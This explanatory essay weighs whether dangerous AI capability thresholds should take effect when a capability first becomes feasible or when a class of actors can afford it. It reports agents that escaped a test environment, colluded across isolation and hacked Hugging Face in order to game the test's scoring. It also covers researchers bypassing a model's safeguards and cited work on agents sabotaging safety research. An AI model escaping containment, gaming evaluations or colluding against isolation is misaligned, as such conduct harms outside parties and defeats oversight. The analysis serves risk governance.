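# Should dangerous AI capability thresholds be defined by feasibility or by affordable access?

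## What a capability threshold is and when it can trigger

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that requires a model's developer or a government to take a specified action once the model reaches it. Leading AI companies began publishing such thresholds in late 2023. Most concern a model's ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons, to attack computer systems, or to speed up AI research. They usually describe what a model can do but not what it costs to do it, although that cost tends to fall quickly after the first success.

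In a hypothetical case, an AI system in Year 1 can break into the control network of a regional water utility at a cost of $1 million per successful break-in. The cost then falls by the same factor every year, reaching $1,000 in Year 5, while the capability stays the same. In which year should a rule written for that capability begin to apply?

### What crossing a threshold sets off

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes the logic as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must if necessary delay release or further development until it does. Protections include securing the model's weights (the learned numerical parameters needed to run it) against theft and limiting deployment. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes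 companies restricting a model to verified users at a lower threshold and withholding it from the public at a higher one, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns. Halting deployment or development altogether goes further. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite a count by the evaluation group METR: of twelve company policies, nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

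A capability threshold is a proxy for expected harm, which is harder to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. A company that crossed it could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, the paper advises companies to choose a risk threshold first, use it to help decide which capabilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then base most decisions on those capabilities.

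Price affects that middle step. Koessler and colleagues objected in 2024 that companies looked mostly at whether a model could cause large-scale harm and too little at how likely the harm was. For instance, malicious actors may have no access to the model, and a threshold that ignores this can be too strict. A price of $1 million per success similarly shuts out most attackers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk. Whoever writes a threshold must therefore decide how to treat price before knowing how it will change.

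### Feasibility and affordable access

A capability is feasible when at least one actor can achieve it, whatever it costs. It is affordable to a stated class of actors when members of that class can obtain and pay for the means to achieve it. Let C(t) be the lowest total cost of achieving the capability once at time t, and let B be the most a member of the class would spend. Affordable access begins when C(t) first drops to B or below, provided members of the class have some way to obtain the means.

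A threshold with a feasibility trigger is crossed when any actor can achieve the capability, while one with an access trigger is crossed when the stated class of actors can obtain and afford it. The gap between the two is the time from the capability's first demonstration until that class can afford it. In the invented case, where the class is hobbyists with a budget of $1,000, the gap is four years.

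Even a test of what a model can do "whatever it costs" has a budget, because testers can only observe whether the model succeeds or fails with a certain amount of money and computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on a suite of narrow hacking tasks and found that they solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and sometimes as many as 50 million. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word, and the token budget is the amount of text a model may process in one attempt.) With a smaller budget, the testers would have recorded those as tasks the models couldn't do. On two longer simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

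Some evaluators set the budget in dollars. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for attack and defence, caps the cost of each run, stops any agent that exceeds the cap and counts the run as a failure. Most of the successful models finished well below the cap, so its exact level probably mattered little in that study, but it can determine the result on harder tasks.

AISI also found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points and there is no single budget at which the capability appears. In a made-up example, a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points with each doubling, which brings it to 30% at 16 million tokens. An attacker who needs the first attempt to work will prefer the larger budget, but one who can fail without consequence will prefer the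 smaller, because it takes 10 million tokens per success on average instead of about 53 million. A threshold therefore has to include both a success rate and a token budget, or else the average number of tokens per success, which combines them.

Feasibility and affordable access are two points on one cost curve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formalises such a curve for training. In its model, performance depends on the money invested, and the same investment yields better performance as chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient. In the paper's example, nobody can reach "Capability X" at time 0. It becomes feasible at time 1, when the actor with the most to spend, a large investor, can reach it. A mid-sized company reaches it at time 2 and an individual at time 3.

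If we extend the invented curve backward, the price four years before Year 1 is $1 billion, which a government might have paid for a target it cared about enough. Real curves may not extend that far back. Pilz and colleagues note that capabilities may emerge abruptly even while measured performance improves smoothly. In that case, perhaps no realistic sum would have bought the capability a year earlier, and the first demonstration marks a more abrupt change than the curve suggests. Someone still has to spend enough on testing to notice it.

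All of this concerns a fixed capability, meaning a constant level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach over time. Reaching the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence, has become more expensive. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner treats the two as different targets for policy. She counts helping a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox as a fixed capability.

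### What the price includes

The price of a successful attack includes training the model, running it, and everything else the attack needs. Training costs far more than running. The research institute RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. At that rate, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost under $500, although prices differ for newer models and an attack may take many attempts.

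Zhang describes a threat actor by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Spending on AI can make up for some of the others. AISI's tenfold increase in token budget improved results without requiring any particular technical skill from the operator, so in that setting money replaced expertise. Physical work is harder to replace this way. Karnofsky pictures the models behind his thresholds as remote workers, who can write code, make plans and give advice but cannot do work that requires being on site. Making a biological weapon involves a good deal of such work.

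Non-AI costs limit how far the total cost of an attack can fall. Suppose that a different attack also costs $1 million in Year 1, including $20,000 for equipment and materials whose price doesn't change. If the cost of the AI falls a thousandfold, the total falls to about $21,000, far above the $1,000 it would reach if AI were the only cost. Published dollar figures can easily omit non-AI costs. For example, the totals in *Beyond Success Rate* cover model use and paid look-up services, but exclude computing infrastructure, storage and analysts' time.

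The same attack also costs different attackers different amounts. A state that already has hacking teams and tools pays only the marginal cost of another operation, which RAND puts much lower than the full cost of building the ability from nothing. Strictly speaking, each class of actor therefore has its own cost curve.

### Four routes to a capability

An actor can get access to a capable model by training one, paying to use one as a service, downloading its weights, or stealing them. Of these routes, training depends most directly on price. Pilz and colleagues model it first, assuming for simplicity that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Cheaper chips and better algorithms let more actors train such models every year, although a developer also needs data and skilled engineers.

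Customers who use a model as a service pay by the token, and someone else has paid to train it. But the developer decides who may buy access and can monitor use, filter requests and cut customers off. A low price therefore gives access only to people the developer accepts or fails to catch.

The public cannot buy access to an open-weight model's weights, or parameters, before release. Afterwards, anyone can download, run and modify them. The download is typically free, and users pay only for computing on their own machine or a rented one. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that running models this way limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. Zhang stresses that the developer cannot reverse the release and that malicious users can remove the model's safety training.

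Whether someone can steal a model's weights depends on the thief's resources and the developer's security. Theft avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, someone with stolen weights needs only the computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, rather than all the inputs required to reproduce the model. When RAND reported in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

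A release or a leak can give people access to a model in a single day, without any change in price. The price of running a model can also fall for years while outsiders have no access, because the developer keeps the model for internal use. An access trigger based only on price would fail in both cases, so the trigger must also account for the release condition, the terms on which people can use the model.

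### Affordable to whom?

An access trigger has to specify a class of actors. RAND's 2024 report provides a scale of five "operational capacity" categories, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. Each category describes an operation by its staff, duration and budget. The last column below applies these budgets to the invented break-in, which costs roughly $178,000 in Year 2, $32,000 in Year 3 and $5,600 in Year 4.

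| Category | Staff and time | Budget for one operation | When the invented capability fits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Year 5 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Year 4 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | Year 1 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Year 1 |
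| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Year 1 or earlier |

There is no gap for a crime syndicate, but it lasts three years for a lone professional and four for an amateur. As the price falls, richer groups can also afford more successes. A syndicate with $1 million can pay for one in Year 1 and a thousand in Year 5.

RAND drew up these categories for hacking operations, with the theft of model weights in mind, so they apply less well to biological weapons. RAND describes them as thresholds along a continuum, and the budgets leave out the infrastructure that more capable groups already own. OC3 also includes disgruntled employees, who have far less money than a syndicate but can reach sensitive systems from the inside. Other proposals define the attacker mainly by skill or type. Karnofsky sets one threshold at helping a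 nonexpert with a chemical or biological weapon and others at helping a moderately resourced state programme. At least one developer already includes a budget in its cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that threshold, which specifies a talented undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing.

### The three positions

Supporters of a feasibility trigger would apply the rule to the invented capability in Year 1, arguing that a single well-funded attacker can do the damage and that defences take time to build. Supporters of an access trigger would wait until Year 4 or Year 5, when a stated class of actors could afford the capability, arguing that the harm grows with the number of people able to attempt an attack and that early restrictions have drawbacks. A third group would use both dates, starting security and preparation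 at the first demonstration and adding measures as access widens. The time between the two dates would be what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to build defences against what attackers will soon have.

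## The case for triggering when a capability first becomes possible

Supporters of a feasibility trigger argue that defences take time to build, that nobody can undo the release or theft of a model, that one actor with the capability is enough to cause some harms, and that the developer can notice the capability before anyone else. These arguments are independent, and some support acting even before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

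### Tripwires and deadlines

Karnofsky calls a capability that sets off a commitment a tripwire, and proposes five criteria for choosing one. The capability must pose a plausible threat to society if developers deployed it widely without protections. Those protections must be hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. Without them, there must be a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The description of the capability must be precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test, and the capability must be something that might emerge fairly soon. Under these criteria, the developer considers what would happen if many people had the model, and has to act before they do.

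The damage criterion excludes capabilities that society could adapt to in time. AI that helps with large-scale fraud might not meet it, because early losses could lead banks to improve fraud detection before the damage became very large. Karnofsky's six candidates are helping a nonexpert make a basic chemical or biological weapon, helping state programmes make advanced ones, raising a state's hacking ability to the level of the top intelligence services, greatly speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating AI research.

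*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports what 20 experts broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop about AI systems that do AI research. The first of its two thresholds is reached when AI agents "automate most internal research", meaning that a lab would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and should be able to detect agents misusing computing power. The higher threshold is reached when agents can rapidly develop catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. By then, developers should be promptly disclosing catastrophic risks to their governments and have security that can stop well-resourced thieves. The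 paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They are deadlines for having these measures in place, so developers have to start preparing well before a model reaches them.

In practice, these supporters use "feasible" to mean feasible for a well-funded actor rather than at any price. Almost any capability is feasible with enough money, so a trigger that ignored cost would apply to everything. These proposals avoid that problem by including a budget. Karnofsky's nonexpert has a moderate amount of time and money, and his AI research tripwire requires AI to do the work of a top company's research teams at a similar total cost. His persuasion tripwire is defined by effect per dollar. The workshop's higher threshold allows less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. That limit is still generous, since 100 times the training cost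 that RAND cites for GPT-4 is about $8 billion.

### Defences take time to build

Suppose a defence takes L years to build, and attackers can afford the capability G years after it is first demonstrated. If work on the defence starts at the first demonstration, the defence is ready in time as long as L is no greater than G. If work starts only when attackers can afford the capability, they have L years to use it before the defence is ready, however large G is.

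In the invented case of the water utility, a defence that takes two years to build is ready in Year 3 if work begins in Year 1. That is a year before a lone professional can afford the break-in and two years before an amateur can. If work begins in Year 5, amateurs can attack an unprepared utility until Year 7. A crime syndicate can already afford the break-in in Year 1, so even a feasibility trigger leaves the utility exposed to that attacker for two years.

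The time needed to prepare varies greatly by threat. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. A few weeks' head start may have been enough. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, systems to detect new pathogens and screening of synthetic DNA orders, take much longer. According to Clymer and colleagues, most safety practices for automated AI research need more than two years of preparation, though they don't break that figure down by practice.

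A head start is also useful because whoever has the capability first can use it for defence. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". In this period, a leading developer can warn governments and use its more advanced model to build protective tools. Heim and Pilz expect this to work better in cybersecurity than in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. They want governments to respond especially early in fields where attack is easier.

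Supporters of an access trigger could answer that a rule might start work on the defence two years before the price is expected to reach $1,000. In the invented case, that would be Year 3, when a break-in costs about $32,000. But this requires a reliable price forecast, whereas a feasibility trigger requires only a demonstration of the capability. If the price fell 32-fold over the following year, amateurs could afford the break-in in Year 4, a year before the defence was ready.

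A costly demonstration may also never matter in practice. If the price stayed at $1 million, defending against amateurs would waste money. Karnofsky accepts some risk of waste, as long as the damage that protections are expected to prevent outweighs their expense and any delays to beneficial uses of AI. On that test, the case for starting early is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. He cites trillions of dollars in lost output from COVID-19, compared with about $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, a very destructive cyberattack in 2017. He also thinks that someone with the right expertise could plausibly make some biological weapons on a modest budget. If so, the main obstacle is a shortage of expertise, which a capable AI adviser could remove without any further fall in price.

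### Release and theft are irreversible

Planning around the gap between when a capability becomes possible and when it becomes affordable is risky, because the release or theft of a model's weights can end that gap in a day, and nobody can undo either. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that exports of advanced chips are also hard to reverse. Once the chips have left the country, a government may be unable to stop their owners from using them to train or run dangerous models.

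In January 2025, the evaluation group METR extended this argument to training. A developer can end misuse by customers if it stops offering a model to the public, and end the risks of internal use if it stops using the model itself, but someone might still steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid training models they can't handle safely.

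A leak may also get worse with time. Clymer and colleagues consider models that can improve themselves, which could become extremely dangerous months or years after they are stolen or copy themselves out of the developer's systems. Karnofsky adds that a state could use one generation of stolen weights to help steal the next.

Publishing weights is a deliberate decision, so a rule could require safeguards only at that point. That would address release but not theft, because preventing theft requires security from the moment the weights exist. Such security may not be available. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it cited RAND's judgement that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". A trigger that required this level of protection would amount to a ban on training the model, at least until security improved.

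### Harms that need no diffusion

METR also argued in 2025 that a powerful model can cause harm before its developer releases it, because employees might misuse it or it might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Society already expects researchers who study dangerous pathogens to take strict precautions long before anyone uses the results, and METR thinks developers of the most powerful AI should do the same.

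Automated AI research is the clearest example. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the top teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each. A model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, and a company or country that was only a few months ahead could soon have vastly more capable AI than anyone else. This could concentrate power among very few people even if nobody outside the developer had access to the model. Automating research could also weaken human oversight. Clymer and colleagues describe how agents with goals of their own might falsify safety experiments, plant flaws in training data or use the company's computers for unapproved projects.

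States are another exception, because a government that wants a weapon may pay a price that would stop anyone else. For harms like these, an access trigger would have to define its class of actors as states or the developer. If the developer can already afford the capability when first demonstrating it, the two triggers start on the same day.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides a test of this argument. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see the most they could do. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), the most capable model involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known case of autonomous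 AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

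The direct damage was limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The consequences for OpenAI were larger. It locked away the prototype, paused some training, kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold, and made monitoring compulsory for much of its research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced similar escapes by their models about a week apart, and that both companies paused some evaluations.

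The incident confirms that a capable model can harm outsiders without any release, sale or theft. An access trigger that counted only outside users would not have applied to the prototype. The cost of the attack did not prevent it either. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Few attackers could have paid for that much at the time, but OpenAI was supplying it as part of a test. Even so, the budget did not make everything feasible. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident, and most of the agents' discussion concerned those 198. METR says that some tasks were impossible.

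The incident is much weaker evidence of catastrophe. The damage was far below Karnofsky's $10 billion, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power. The incident also shows a problem with feasibility triggers. A developer normally tests a model to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, but in this case the test led to the harm. A rule that took effect only after the results came in would have been too late, so safeguards for the test itself must be based on a forecast of what the model might do.

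In this case those safeguards already existed. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Karnofsky's criteria set a high bar for burdensome protections, but developers don't need to wait for a tripwire before using ones as easy to apply as these.

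### Does keeping a model internal make it safe?

By November, the companies' own staff were arguing about this. According to more than two dozen sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some people at the companies and elsewhere proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use and releasing only products built with them. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

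The proposal for internal use makes sense if most of the danger comes from outside users. Anthropic rejected that assumption, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's statement, since an internal model did most of the damage. Internal use keeps the model from malicious customers and lets the developer contain it more strictly than a public product, but it leaves the risks from theft, insiders and misaligned agents. It also gives a few companies exclusive use of the most powerful systems, and METR had already objected in 2025 to letting a few people decide in secret how to use such models.

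### What the developer can see

A feasibility trigger depends on someone noticing the first demonstration. Heim and Pilz expect the developers that spend the most on computing to be the first to discover most dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities require high performance. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track models used internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work but that the company did not plan to release. The public learned about it from Anthropic's own risk report.

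A developer can fail to notice something even when it has the means to. One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. Hugging Face detected the later intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

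A developer may also have reasons not to disclose a dangerous capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's admission that its earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would require very costly protections or even a pause. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company that found dangerous biological capabilities might hesitate to tell a government likely to crack down. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments continuously test internal models and interview or survey technical staff, so that they don't have to rely on the company's announcement.

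### False alarms

Early triggers will sometimes prove unnecessary, and developers may stop taking them seriously. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, because it feared misuse. People still disagree about whether this was a false alarm. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in its later account of the episode. He argued that its new position favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 didn't cause serious harm, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never materialises.

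Tests often can't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability either. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could realistically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test would remain that could show this. He would therefore assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on that, knowingly accepting some false alarms.

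Anthropic has faced this uncertainty. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and it kept them when it revised its policy in 2026. But it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not implement the protections required at higher levels. Anthropic said this was partly because ambiguous evidence made a weak public case for action, and partly because it could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. This suggests that developers can accept an uncertain trigger if the required response is manageable, but are likely to abandon a rule that demands a very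 burdensome one.

Governments can also overreact. In June 2026, the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins blame a lack of preparation and expect more crackdowns unless the government develops expertise and standard procedures in advance.

OpenAI's response to the risks of its Astra model was more limited. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the model's release and introducing new safety practices because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded Astra had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI still planned a broad release,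 but would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

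## The case for triggering when many actors can afford it

In Year 1 of the invented case, the organisations that could pay $1 million for a break-in are mostly governments, large companies and established criminal groups. Supporters of an access trigger argue that society can already deal with most of them, since other states can retaliate against a government and courts can punish a company. By Year 5, the price is $1,000, so anyone with a grudge and some savings could attack, and no police force can watch them all.

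### Who attacks, and on what budget

Some historical evidence supports this argument. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, recall in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that 15-year-olds could once take down leading shopping sites and search engines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) matches attacks to RAND's categories of attacker. In its scenarios, amateurs send phishing messages, lone professionals buy passwords and steal data for extortion, and the most capable states carry out espionage. These scenarios are modelling examples, not a count of real attacks, so they don't show that attackers with small budgets cause most of the harm.

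Price also deters criminals who could afford to pay it. A syndicate that expects to collect $20,000 from a victim won't spend $1 million on the attack. For-profit crime therefore becomes a danger when an attack costs less than it is likely to bring in, which may be years after the first syndicate could afford one. This reasoning fails for attackers who want destruction or secrets, and deterrence fails for groups that a friendly government shelters. It also matters whether a single attack would be catastrophic or manageable.

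### What early restrictions cost

Safeguards burden legitimate users from the day they take effect. The burden is especially heavy in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, than for any earlier model. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admits that this hurts its relations with customers.

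When a company withholds a model because of a dangerous capability that few people can afford to use, it also withholds everything else the model can do, and most of that may already be cheap. A supporter of a feasibility trigger could argue that early restrictions take little away from legitimate users, because a price high enough to exclude most attackers excludes most legitimate users too. That is true only of the dangerous capability itself.

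### Marginal risk

Restricting a capability achieves little if people can get it just as easily elsewhere. This idea can be formalized as marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools. It equals R₁ − R₀, where R₀ is the expected harm per year without the new model and R₁ is the expected harm per year with it. For example, if attackers using existing tools caused $50 million of damage a year and a new model would raise this to $52 million, withholding the model would prevent $2 million of damage a year.

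A new model that only matches existing models' capabilities, but at a tenth of the price, may add a lot of risk because many more attackers can afford it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the added risk as minimal only when the same capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Comparing two models' test scores doesn't show whether it is.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not when it creates a new one, such as an AI system escaping human control. They would measure the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

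Restricting a model may still be useful even when a rival model is equally capable. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list conditions that must hold before a company can weaken its safeguards without increasing total misuse. Attackers must know that the rival model can help them, and must be able to switch to it easily. Switching from a commercial service to an open-weight model may be difficult, for example because of the computing power it needs. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. Accidents are a separate concern, because they tend to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models.

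### Which baseline?

R₀ depends on which existing tools count. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose that damage in the example was $10 million a year before modern AI, and that existing models raised it to $50 million. The new model raises it to $52 million, which is $42 million above the pre-AI baseline but only $2 million above the post-AI one. The developer can use the smaller figure to judge what withholding the model would achieve, while a government can use the larger one to judge how much risk AI has added altogether.

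Developers have not settled on one baseline. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies referred to competitors' models in some way. Meta's policy counted a model as critical only if the attack would not happen without that model. Read literally, this would exempt two equally capable models, because an attacker could always use the other. Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport rules, for instance, require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. But according to the brief, it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

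### Kapoor and Narayanan on resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan make a broader argument against restricting models early. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson's suggestion that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation of what companies may sell. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through executive orders or emergency powers. They don't rule such interventions out, but want stronger justification for each of these features, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists.

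Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, because its core techniques are well known, and they believe publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To contain the capabilities, a government would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit paid access too. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the effort and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared.

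Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, the response was to make software safer rather than to have governments restrict computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and repaired it more effectively. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no unaided human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. Such measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

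They concede that the internet's early years were painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, that limiting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. And they admit that the US government is bad at the coordinated, long-term work that resilience requires, which is one reason restrictions on a few companies look attractive.

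This argument counts against restrictions at the first demonstration, but it doesn't support delaying investment in defences, which Kapoor and Narayanan want before a capability becomes widely available. The argument also doesn't support restricting a model once many people can afford equivalents, because a restriction would achieve least by then. An access trigger that follows their advice would have to set off some other response, such as emergency help for the most exposed organisations.

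### The Fable 5 export controls

A dispute in June 2026 tested the argument that a restriction is pointless when the capability is available elsewhere. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

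*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and a source familiar with the company says they gave it 90 minutes. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from accessing the models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

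Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk against a post-AI baseline. Suspending Fable 5 also couldn't take the capability away from anyone, because people could still run Kimi on their own machines.

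The suspension also affected users abroad. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a British MP who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that even some experts who favour export controls on advanced AI found the order puzzling because it applied to allies as well as adversaries.

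### The government's case

Officials were concerned about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, not only about the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Nolan reports that an administration official said no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This capability threshold applies regardless of what cheaper models can do. It also offers a reply to Anthropic's comparison, because a weaker model may reproduce one demonstration but has no Mythos-level abilities that a more effective bypass could expose.

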